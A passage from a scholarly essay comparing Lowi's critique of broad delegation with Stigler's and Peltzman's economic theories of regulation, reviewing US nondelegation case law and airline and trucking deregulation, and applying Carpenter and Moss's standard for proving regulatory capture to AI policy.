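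*Prodelegation* (Mashaw, 1985) accepts that administrators make political decisions and argues that they should. Voters seldom know how their representative voted on a particular clause, but they choose a President every four years with some idea of the officials that President will appoint. If statutes give those officials discretion, an election can change policy without new legislation, which is slow and easy to block.

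Lowi had reason to reject this. In his 2009 letter he argued that broad delegation only appears to strengthen presidents, because it raises public expectations that none of them can meet. Companies and workers also have no stable law to rely on if each administration can redefine "safe". A presidential election fought over war and the economy is poor evidence of what voters think about a chemical in factories.

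Schuck (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, reports that Mashaw later added two arguments. The first is that detailed statutes can produce injustice in individual cases and ignore local conditions. The second is that voters can judge a legislator more easily by support for a broad phrase, such as "protect the public health", than by support for a specific compromise between competing values. Schuck agrees with Mashaw on most points but finds the second argument implausible as a general matter. A phrase that nearly every politician would endorse seems unlikely to help voters tell them apart.

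Schuck defends delegation by arguing that legislators struggle to predict what their laws will do, and that policies usually fail because Congress did not see how the details would defeat its purpose. An agency can discover such problems by proposing a specific rule and hearing from the people it would affect. Schuck also considers agencies the most accessible place for public participation, because taking part in a rulemaking tends to cost less than lobbying Congress, and because most people cannot tell whether they have anything to object to until an agency proposes something specific, such as an emission limit.

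His point about knowledge is a serious objection to Lowi, whose remedy assumes that someone can write the rule in advance. His point about access is weaker, because public interest groups were rarely in touch with the EPA while it drafted its air pollution rules. Taking part in a rulemaking may cost less than a campaign in Congress but still more than most citizens' groups can afford.

In 1999 Schoenbrod helped draft a bill that would have kept the agencies' expertise by letting them continue to write regulations, but would have required Congress to vote those regulations into law. Congress had given itself a weaker power in 1996, a fast procedure for cancelling rules, and cancelled none in the first three years. Schoenbrod took this as proof that legislators avoid responsibility. Schuck thought that the threat of cancellation was enough to make agencies consult the relevant committees. Congress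 has since cancelled dozens of rules, mostly soon after a change of President and mostly rules that the previous administration had issued late in its term. Party conflict explains that record at least as well as Schoenbrod's or Schuck's account does.

Schuck argues that other institutions constrain agencies. Congressional committees question them and control their budgets, the White House reviews their important rules, and courts and journalists examine what they do. In his account, interest groups also constrain agencies by alerting Congress when one strays. This is close to the pluralist view that Lowi attacked. Schuck treats groups mainly as monitors, while Lowi saw them as parties to the bargain. Schuck does report some evidence that supports Lowi, which is that many consumer and environmental groups opposed giving Congress a veto over agency rules. They expected industry to try again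 to change the rules through congressional staff.

Lowi's programme also gives the courts a role, but Schuck sees no principled way for a judge to decide how specific a statute must be. He also doubts that striking down a statute simply returns the question to Congress, because the majority that passed it may no longer exist. A court that asked only for clearer wording could therefore end the programme the statute created. Greve (2023), in *Delegation in Context*, looks to the 1935 cases for a richer doctrine and warns that any simple limit on delegation will soon become a question of how much delegation is too much. The legal scholar Blake Emerson argues that judges cannot rely on liberty or democracy to decide where to draw the line, because most delegations serve some aspects of these values and harm others.

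Lowi answered that a court need only find a law impossible to implement because Congress supplied no guidelines. That test works for the Recovery Act, but very few statutes give so little guidance.

### When Congress chooses to delegate

Both sides tend to assume that Congress delegates a great deal. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, tried to measure how much. They compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a component or buy it. Legislators need time and expertise to write the details of a law themselves, but if they leave the details to an agency, they risk a policy they dislike. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore expect legislators to delegate more on complex subjects, and less when the other party holds the presidency.

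Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 major federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law they calculated the share of its main provisions that gave officials discretion, *r*. They then counted how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, *k*, such as spending limits, expiry dates and compulsory hearings. The law's discretion score was

*d* = *r* − *r* × (*k*/14).

If half of a law's provisions delegate and it contains seven kinds of constraint, for example, the score is 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.25.

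The average discretion score was 0.18 on a zero-to-one scale. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and 25 gave officials no discretion at all, most of them laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage. Divided government lowered the score by about four percentage points, and laws on complex subjects scored higher, as predicted. Discretion was highest in the 1960s and then declined as Congress attached more constraints, though the share of provisions that delegated stayed fairly steady. Lowi was writing near the peak, and Epstein and O'Halloran suggest this made his fear of ever-growing delegation understandable.

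Their figures count against steady growth, but they are a poor measure of what worried Lowi. The index gives every provision equal weight. A law with 99 precise provisions and one telling an agency to make workplaces safe would score at most 0.01, even if everything important depended on the word "safe". The constraints also include duties to consult outside parties, exemptions for particular industries and compensation for groups that bear costs. These restrict officials, but Lowi would have seen some of them as statutory grants of authority to interest groups.

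The pattern across subjects is also hard for critics of delegation to explain. Congress writes tax law in great detail, even though taxes are complicated and unpopular. Legislators who wanted only to escape hard choices would leave them to an agency. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that members write detailed tax law because it lets them award tax breaks to organised groups. They also cite the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which set import duties at specific figures, many of which the industries themselves supplied. A legislature can evidently bargain with interest groups and write the result as a clear rule.

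Lowi could reply that opponents can at least find such a favour in the statute book and see who voted for it. That is an advantage, but a smaller one than he promised. On airline safety, meanwhile, Congress prefers to delegate. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that members get little credit when planes fly safely and intense scrutiny when one crashes. That sounds much like the blame avoidance Schoenbrod describes.

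### Current US law

US courts uphold a delegation if Congress has supplied an intelligible principle, meaning some guidance for the agency to follow. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, the Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928 and has consistently upheld delegations since, except during a brief period in the 1930s. In 2001 it unanimously approved a section of the Clean Air Act that told the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had almost never felt qualified to second-guess Congress on how much judgement to leave to others. Schoenbrod suspects that some justices do think they could enforce a stricter rule but fear the political reaction to striking down expert agencies' work.

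The Court has been bolder about who interprets unclear statutes. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a practice called Chevron deference. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about who pays for government-required observers on fishing boats, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. Ballotpedia places the ruling and a 2022 decision that restricted the EPA's authority in a wider trend towards limiting federal agencies.

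*Loper Bright* does less for juridical democracy than it may seem to. It moves the interpretation of ambiguous statutory language from agencies to courts, but Congress can still write ambiguous statutes or delegate openly. If a statute told an agency to set "appropriate" safety standards for AI models, the agency would still choose the standards, and a court would check that it had stayed within its authority and given sound reasons.

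The nondelegation doctrine itself came before the Court in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a provision that Schoenbrod had criticised in 2002 as a hidden tax. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate. Every quarter a private non-profit company, whose directors come largely from the industry and from groups that benefit from the fund, estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate. A federal appeals court had held that the combination of Congress's grant to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company was unconstitutional.

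The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. The requirement that the subsidies be "sufficient" met this test because it barred the FCC from raising less or more than the programme needed. The Court relied on the 1940 coal decision to uphold the private company's role. The FCC appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, so in law the company only advises. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought Congress had given away its power to tax by failing to set a rate or a cap.

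This approach depends on who has the final say and gives little weight to how often they use it. Under the FCC's rules, the quarterly figures take effect if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. An arrangement in which a private body's proposals almost always pass unchanged can be constitutional and still fit Lowi's pattern.

A dispute over horse racing shows how easily Congress can fix the legal defect. In 2020, Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for racetracks, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court struck this down in November 2022 because the Commission could not rewrite the rules. Congress gave the Commission that power the next month, and other appeals courts upheld the amended law. The dispute then turned to the authority's enforcement powers, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the matter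 in light of *Consumers' Research*.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not authorise the President to impose tariffs. The Court based its ruling on its interpretation of the statute and did not hold that Congress had delegated too much.

### Arrangements that rest on no statute

Even the doctrine Lowi wanted would restrict only the power Congress delegates by statute. A court needs a statute to strike down and a plaintiff harmed by it. There is usually no such statute or plaintiff when an AI developer voluntarily lets a government institute test a model or publishes a safety framework. Congress has transferred no lawmaking power, and the company can withdraw. A court also cannot order Congress to decide the matter, even if the judge thinks Congress should have done so.

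The Recovery Act's last months illustrate the gap. In June 1935, weeks after the Schechter decision, Congress repealed the President's power to approve and enforce codes. But it extended the rest of the scheme for some months and kept an antitrust exemption for certain voluntary agreements among firms. The Court's objection to codes that bound people who had never agreed to them did not apply to agreements that bound only their signatories.

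Lowi's other reforms have the same limit. An expiry date requires a statute. Agencies generally have to publish a draft rule and invite comments only when they mean to bind people, so an agency that relies on an agreement can avoid the comments, the public record and the lawsuit. Lowi distrusted this kind of informal dealing most, and his only remedy for it is for Congress to legislate. A strict nondelegation doctrine might even encourage such dealing. If courts rejected vague statutes and legislators could not agree on precise ones, officials who wanted to act would have little except agreements to use.

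The doctrine would become relevant if Congress gave a private arrangement legal force, for example by requiring developers to follow safety standards written by an industry body. This would raise the same issue as the poultry code did in 1935. Under *Consumers' Research*, such a law would probably survive if a government agency could reject or change the standards. The federal doctrine does not apply to state or European laws, but state and EU courts apply their own limits on delegation.

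## Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation

Lowi blamed vague statutes for the power of organised groups. Stigler paid little attention to how legislators worded their laws and asked what each side stood to gain. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a product that industries want and politicians supply. Stigler's central claim was that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them.

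According to *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electricity companies in the early 1960s and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. Stigler first concluded that regulation did very little. His student Sam Peltzman then found that federal deposit insurance, which a new bank effectively needed in order to open, had greatly reduced the number of new banks. Peltzman, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, recalls that Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". The answer stayed the same, and Stigler's 1971 article gives the reduction as 60 percent. So regulation could have large effects without helping the people it was supposed to protect, and Stigler's theory grew out of asking who did benefit.

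### What an industry wants

Unlike a company, a government can legally force people to pay money or obey orders. Stigler listed four ways an industry might want to use that power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from the state is a subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, though some of them carried no mail. But a subsidy attracts new firms, which claim a share of it. Stigler gave the example of the leading universities, which had won federal money for research but had found no way to stop other universities from applying for it.

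An industry can avoid this problem if the government keeps new firms out. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between states, had not let in any new major airline since Congress created it in 1938. In trucking, the Interstate Commerce Commission was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences. Yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1966, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

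Industries also want the government to hold back substitutes for their products and encourage complements, the goods people use with those products. Butter producers would like less margarine and more bread. Airlines lobbied for federal subsidies to airports, and building unions used building codes to keep out materials that saved labour.

Finally, an industry may want the government to fix prices. Control of entry is often not enough, because firms already in the industry can still undercut one another. A trucking company with a licence could buy more trucks, so truckers needed official minimum rates to earn more than a competitive return.

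The government's limits on oil imports, which began in 1959, show why an industry might prefer import controls to cash subsidies. The limits kept domestic prices high and cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Stigler supposed that the refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with anyone who opened a new refinery. The official reason for the quotas was national defence, and Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have protected domestic oil just as well and raised revenue for the Treasury.

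Even a powerful industry does not get the regulation that would maximise its total profit. Because small firms have votes, they tend to do better under regulation than in the market. In 1959 the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Official procedures also cost money. Stigler cited an estimate that federal reviews raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. And outsiders gain a say in the industry's business, as when a town persuades regulators to keep an unprofitable railway line open.

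### What it pays, and why voters do not stop it

A political party needs votes and resources, and Stigler thought an industry seeking regulation had to supply both. It can contribute to campaigns, lend executives to run fundraising committees and give jobs to party workers. It can also rally its members and try to calm its opponents. Stigler conjectured that so many politicians were lawyers because any company can send business to a legislator's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor. Competition between parties limits how much any one of them can demand, because its rivals can offer the same services for less.

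Most voters would put up with the oil quotas because each had little to gain from opposing them. The United States had roughly 205 million people in 1971, so the quotas cost each person about $25 a year. To oppose them, a voter would have to learn that they existed, work out their effect on the price of petrol and heating oil, and find out how a representative had voted. Few people would do that for $25, especially when one more vote would almost certainly make no difference. A refining company, which could have millions of dollars at stake, would follow the subject closely.

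Stigler believed that voters would reject the oil quotas in a direct and informed ballot. But a country cannot hold a ballot on every such policy, so voters elect representatives to decide hundreds of them. Someone who cares strongly about schools or a war will not change sides over oil quotas. A candidate who opposed every special favour, from farm subsidies to unnecessary navy shipyards, would win only mild gratitude from the public, while the industries that stood to lose them would work hard to elect someone else.

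Stigler's argument builds on Olson's account of why large groups often fail to organise. It explains well how a costly policy can survive in a democracy, but it is less helpful for predicting which industries will succeed in getting the regulation they want, since a great many have concentrated interests and want something from government. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he could offer only plausible guesses, such as that an industry with a few large firms will spend more on lobbying.

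### Truck weights

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. One limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Every state had such a limit by the early 1930s, and in some states the railroads had plainly influenced it. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one.

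For the country as a whole, Stigler compared the limits with three features of each state. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so he expected higher limits where farms had more of them. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so he expected higher limits where the average rail journey was long and the railroads had less to fear. The public wanted to protect its roads, so he expected higher limits where more of the roads had a strong surface. His result for four-wheel trucks, in thousands of pounds, was

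limit = 12.28 + 0.0336*F* + 0.0287*H* + 0.2641*R*.

*F* is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers, *H* is the average rail haul in miles, and *R* is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. All three coefficients were statistically significant and had the sign Stigler expected. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Together, the three variables accounted for about half of the variation in limits among the 48 states (R-squared = 0.502).

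Stigler's equation predicts a weight limit of about 30,000 pounds for New York, where the actual limit was 33,600, and about 19,600 for Louisiana, where it was 13,400. It correctly puts New York well above Louisiana, but only because New York had more farm trucks and better roads. New York's rail hauls were shorter, which on Stigler's reasoning should have made its limit lower. The equation's error is also larger for Louisiana, where the railroads' influence was most obvious. Average haul was probably a poor measure of the railroads' power.

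The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. The R-squared fell to 0.243, and road quality was no longer significant, although Stigler's text describes all three variables as significant. This test covered only 46 states because Stigler excluded Texas and Louisiana, the two clearest examples of railroad influence, after he could not convert their payload limits into limits on total weight.

A larger problem is that the data fit other explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, discuss the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's suggestion that long rail hauls may simply indicate a thinly populated state. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so legislators who cared only about safety might also allow them. Stigler's own results partly support this kind of reading. He included road quality in his equation to represent the public's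 interest in its highways, and it mattered for four-wheel trucks.

### Occupational licences

Stigler's second test concerned occupational licensing, which keeps out competitors by making it a crime to work without a licence. He recorded the year each state first licensed each of eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it made up more of the workforce, since it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, since they could organise more easily.

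Only nine of the 22 coefficients were significant, though all nine had the expected sign. States where the share of barbers living in large cities was ten percentage points higher licensed them about two and a half years earlier, but the size of the occupation had no clear effect. The R-squared ranged from 0.007 for embalmers to 0.329 for veterinarians. When Stigler pooled the occupations, concentration in cities was strongly associated with early licensing, but size was not. He called the results "not robust" and partly blamed the data. For example, he had measured the number and location of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had begun licensing them by 1910.

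Stigler also compared occupations, using figures for 1960. Members of licensed occupations earned more, about $8,700 a year on average against $5,800 for the unlicensed. They were also much less likely to work for a business, which would have reason to resist anything that raised their pay. The difference in income is weaker evidence for the theory than the difference in employment, because licensing could itself have raised incomes. Stigler assumed that the licensed occupations had been better paid beforehand, but he did not show it.

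Carrigan and Coglianese also offer a public-interest explanation for the licensing data. If licences protect customers who cannot judge a practitioner's skill, legislators would want them first in cities, where there are many practitioners and many strangers. Stigler's data cannot separate this explanation from his own. His tests show that economic interests and regulation sometimes go together, which is much weaker than his claim about what happens "as a rule".

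### Peltzman's model

Stigler often wrote as though politicians served only the regulated industry. In 1976 Peltzman turned the theory into a mathematical model in which politicians also need support from consumers. Higher prices gain them support from the industry but lose them support from consumers, so a politician who wants as much support as possible will seldom give either side everything it wants.

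A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that consumers buy *q* = 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and that each unit costs 20 to produce. The industry's profit is (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is ½(100 − *p*)². Let the regulator count each dollar of profit as worth *w* dollars of consumer surplus, and choose the price that maximises

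*w*(*p* − 20)(100 − *p*) + ½(100 − *p*)².

Raising the price slightly adds profit at the rate 120 − 2*p* and takes away consumer surplus at the rate 100 − *p*. The regulator stops where the political gain equals the political loss, so that *w*(120 − 2*p*) = 100 − *p*. Solving for the price gives

*p* = (120*w* − 100)/(2*w* − 1).

| Weight on profit, *w* | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
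| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 5 | 55.6 | 1,580 | 988 |
| No weight on consumers | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |

A regulator who weighs both sides equally sets the price at cost. As *w* grows, the price approaches but never reaches the monopoly price of 60. Near 60, raising the price by another dollar adds almost nothing to profit but costs consumers a dollar on each of the roughly 40 units they still buy. Even a regulator who strongly favours the industry can therefore please consumers by setting the price slightly below 60, with little loss of profit.

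A regulator can therefore favour the industry even when it sets a price below the monopoly level. At *w* = 2, the price is well below the monopoly price of 60, but the industry makes 89 percent of the profit a monopolist would make.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory. Every price from 20 up to 60 fits some value of *w*, and nobody can observe *w* directly, so an economist who sees a price of 40 can always say that the regulator must have had a weight of 1.5. Testing the model requires a separate measure of each side's political strength, which Stigler sought in his data on farm trucks and rail hauls.

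Consumers also have competing interests. Michael Levine's *Revisionism Revised* (1981) describes what the legal scholar Richard Posner called "taxation by regulation", in which a regulator lets firms overcharge some customers and makes them spend the extra money on underpriced service for others. A town with a lightly used airport could benefit from this as much as an airline could.

### Criticisms of the theory

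Posner (1974) wrote one of the first reviews of the theory, *Theories of Economic Regulation*. He considered the economists' version the most promising account of capture but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence. Later critics mostly agree, though they differ on how much of the theory remains sound.

Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler's language exaggerates the power of business. Companies often fight new regulations and lose, and Stigler did not foresee the wave of environmental and consumer laws that came in the 1970s despite industry opposition. But Carrigan and Coglianese also think it unfair to judge him by his boldest sentence, since he wrote elsewhere in the article that large industries do not always get what they want.

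Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the White House review of federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's thesis "a kind of fairy tale" in an essay for Lancieri and colleagues and lists rules that do not fit it. Car makers strenuously opposed one of these, a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which officials expected to cost over $600 million a year. Sunstein says regulators usually issue rules because they believe the benefits exceed the costs. He has relevant experience, but he is describing his own motives and those of his colleagues, and officials may not always know how they came to their beliefs. He acknowledges this and suggests that researchers study where regulators get their information.

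Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler treated legislators and agency officials as one actor. Legislators have to win elections, but most agency staff do not, so campaign contributions cannot influence them directly. The theory therefore needs a further step in which legislators reward or punish the agency, and later economists tried to add one. Stigler's assumption that officials act only from self-interest makes predictions easier, but some people join an agency because they believe in its work.

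In 1975 Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. On this view, if a regulation helps established firms, somebody intended it to. Carpenter disputes this inference with the example of a drug regulator who wants only to approve safe medicines. The regulator has years of data on the older companies and little on the new ones, so it is reasonable to trust the older companies sooner. They gain a lasting advantage, although nobody has lobbied for it. The example shows that researchers cannot determine who caused a policy just from who benefits, though it does not show that lobbying is rare.

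### The deregulation of airlines and trucking

Within a decade of Stigler's article, the government dismantled much of the regulation he had described. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and opened trucking to far more competition in 1980. If established firms had acquired these controls and benefited from them, it is hard to explain why those firms allowed Congress to remove them.

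Peltzman had watched an earlier attempt at reform fail while working for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers in 1970 and 1971. He sat on a committee that was considering more competition in rail and truck freight. Writing in ProMarket (2021), he recalls that the truckers and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, lobbied hard against any change, while the railroads and the shippers who stood to gain did little. Then the Republican leader in the House summoned everyone involved to the White House. The proposal died after he explained that most House members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts and would be frightened by a vote on reform.

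That leader, Gerald Ford, was President by 1975, when he told his own council to make the deregulation of transport its highest priority. By about 1980, Congress had enacted everything on the committee's old list. Peltzman attributes this to changed circumstances. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable. The Penn Central, the largest railroad by revenue, had gone bankrupt, and the government was spending billions of dollars to keep its trains running.

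Peltzman (1989) replied more generally, in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, that most of the deregulated industries had stopped making extra profits from regulation and so had little reason to defend it. The pricing example shows how this could happen. If the cost of each unit rises from 20 to 40 and *w* stays at 2, the regulated price rises from 46.7 to 60, but profit falls from 1,422 to 800. Airlines that could not compete on fares competed by adding flights and improving service, which raised their costs in much the same way. Once the extra profit is gone, a politician who keeps the controls annoys consumers and gets little support from the industry.

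The reply fits the railroads well, since many of them were losing money, but it fits trucking poorly. The truckers and the Teamsters would hardly have lobbied so hard for regulation that was worth nothing to them. The chapter *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* similarly finds that interest-group theory explains the deregulation of railroads and air cargo, where the industries wanted it, but not that of trucking or passenger airlines.

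Keeler (1984), in *Theories of regulation and the deregulation movement*, argues that an extended version of Peltzman's model can explain both the decades of regulation and their end. Perhaps it can, but because the model fits both outcomes, economists need to be able to use it to predict when each will occur. Otherwise they are only choosing a new value of *w* after the event.

Levine draws the opposite lesson from the airlines. He proposes that Congress and the agencies usually do try to serve the public, but that private interests sometimes mislead them. Voters and politicians may not notice such a mistake for years, because finding out takes time and effort. Eventually researchers and journalists publicise it, and the government tends to correct it. *What caused airline deregulation*, by McDonnell, summarises a compatible account from a 1985 book by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk. In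 their account, industries had captured the agencies, but members of Congress exposed the favouritism in public hearings, helped by economists' research and by reformers such as Alfred Kahn, who became head of the Civil Aeronautics Board.

This account explains the defeat of the truckers better than Peltzman's does, but it does not easily explain the timing. Economists understood the costs of transport regulation well before 1971, and their knowledge did not save Peltzman's committee. Good evidence seems to have mattered mainly once inflation gave politicians a reason to use it.

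Peltzman later narrowed the theory in his 2021 essay, which separates the creation of a regulation from its operation. Industries often resist new regulation, perhaps more often than they seek it, and he says economists still have no good theory of when governments start or stop regulating. But once an agency exists, the industry learns how to deal with it and usually has a large part in what the agency does. This version drops Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation but keeps most of the rest of his thesis, and it is much closer to Lowi's view.

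### Stigler and Lowi compared

Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, names Lowi among several scholars who described much the same behaviour before Stigler did. He says leading law journals have cited Stigler's article three times as often as the main works of Lowi and three other predecessors combined. Lowi and Stigler agreed that organised interests often obtain public power and use it for themselves, but they disagreed about why this happens and therefore about what might help.

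Stigler's example of truck weight limits is awkward for Lowi's argument. The 7,000-pound limit in Texas and Louisiana was exact, truckers could know it in advance, and no agency had to bargain over what it meant. It had most of the qualities Lowi wanted in a statute, yet it protected the railroads from competition. Like the Smoot-Hawley tariffs, it was a favour to an industry written as a clear rule.

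The law's wording made the favour to the railroads obvious without statistical analysis, because a truck that served two stations could carry only half as much as a truck that served one. If the law had told a commission to set "reasonable" weights, the railroads might have won the same protection through a series of separate decisions that few people would have noticed.

Other examples in Stigler's article fit Lowi's argument about broad delegation better. President Eisenhower imposed the oil quotas under a statute that let him restrict imports when they threatened national security but did not specify what level of imports would do so. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out under a law directing it to license services required by "public convenience and necessity". In both cases, Congress stated a goal, and officials turned it into a benefit for particular firms.

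The two theories can also be combined. Morris Fiorina and Roger Noll, whose work Levine describes, argue that legislators gain votes by helping constituents deal with government agencies. Complicated programmes that give officials a lot of discretion create more of this work, so legislators have a reason to make programmes vaguer than necessary. Lowi traced vague statutes to a mistaken public philosophy, but Fiorina and Noll suggest that legislators would write them even without that philosophy. If that is right, persuading legislators of the value of clear law will achieve little unless their incentives also change.

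Stigler thought the same about agencies. Economists often criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads, and he compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to "change the political support for the Commission" and stop rewarding its members for their services to the carriers. He did not explain how to do either. Lowi's programme of court rulings, early rules and expiry dates is much more specific, but it depends on legislators, whose incentives Stigler thought were the problem.

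Stigler's theory also leaves out Lowi's concern with legitimacy. Stigler measured harm by what regulation cost people, so a bargain that raised no prices and excluded no competitors would not have troubled him.

The history of airline regulation supports Stigler and Lowi on different points. In 1977 and 1978, before Congress changed the law, Kahn's board began to approve discount fares and let airlines onto new routes. It relied on the same phrase about public convenience and necessity that earlier boards had used to keep competitors out for almost forty years. As Stigler would have expected, the wording of the statute evidently had not determined whom it served. By Lowi's standard, a statute that allowed both policies was hardly a law.

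## How to identify capture, and what studies of AI policy have found

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects, so he could treat the airlines' gains from limits on entry as evidence that they had acquired those limits. Carpenter disputed this kind of inference, and in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) he and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard. They complain that people blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, often with no evidence beyond a motive. They define capture as the repeated steering of regulation, in law or in application, away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

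### What an accuser has to show

On this definition, anyone alleging capture needs a benchmark for what the public interest requires in the case at hand. Carpenter and Moss want the benchmark to be "defeasible", meaning specific enough that someone could show it is wrong. "AI should be safe" fails this test because nobody disagrees with it. "No company should release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon" would pass, since opponents can argue that the danger is small or that the benefits of release outweigh it. Carpenter and Moss do not say where the benchmark should come from. Some scholars would base it on what voters and their representatives choose over many elections, and others on an economic cost-benefit analysis.

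The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the benchmark and towards what the industry wanted. The last step is to show that the industry intended this and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. Few accusers complete this step, even though a regulation can also benefit an industry by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of protecting the public.

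A famous letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission shows how people skip the last step. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US Attorney General, advised a railroad president not to seek the Commission's abolition. He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested observer. Two years after the letter, the Commission ordered the southern railroads to cut their rates.

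Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard. Critics told Congress in 1975 that the Board had used its broad discretion to favour the airlines it was supposed to regulate. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines' own actions caused the Board to favour them.

They accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases, but they believe that false accusations are currently more common than missed cases. In AI policy, most contact between companies and officials is private, so an accuser could rarely complete the last step even if the accusation were true. Failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

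### Degrees and directions

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a testing rule would cost $40 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents only $60 million of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $20 million a year, and they call this weak capture. If the rule prevents only $30 million of harm, the public loses $10 million a year and would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, which is strong capture. The distinction depends on results, not motives, so officials who care only about the industry may still produce weak capture. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. If so, Stigler and his followers were too quick to treat evidence of capture as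 a reason to deregulate.

Capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. Stigler wrote mainly about regulation that raises barriers to entry and so protects established firms from new ones. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They think most plausible recent cases are of this type.

One tool of corrosive capture is pre-emption, the use of federal authority to override state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss are more cautious about calling deregulation capture when an elected legislature enacts it, because voters may have wanted it.

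### Channels of influence

Companies can influence officials without offering them anything. AI developers know more than any government about how they train their models, what their internal tests have found and what they plan to release next. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. A company can then affect policy without lying, simply by choosing which results to share and when.

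Public records cover only part of this work. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, used the wording of more than 100,000 job advertisements to work out what some 100 million workers do, and identified over 250,000 people in policy jobs in the United States. They estimate, very roughly, that companies' policy teams are 13 times as large as their lobbying teams. The estimate covers companies in general, not only AI companies, and policy staff help their employers react to politics as well as influence it. Still, it suggests that lobbying disclosures leave out most of the people involved.

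People also move between industry and government. An official who hopes for a job with a company may treat it leniently, and a former official brings the company contacts and knowledge of how decisions are made. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) note in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, later became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer. Governments also have good reasons to hire from industry, because few people outside it have built large models. Anyone who calls such a move capture would have to identify a decision that it changed.

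A third channel is shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials may adopt, sometimes without noticing, the views of people they resemble, know socially or admire for their status. Carpenter and Moss think this channel works better for weakening rules than for creating barriers to entry, because all firms can unite behind a message about lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms at the expense of others. They would count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if companies deliberately caused it for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

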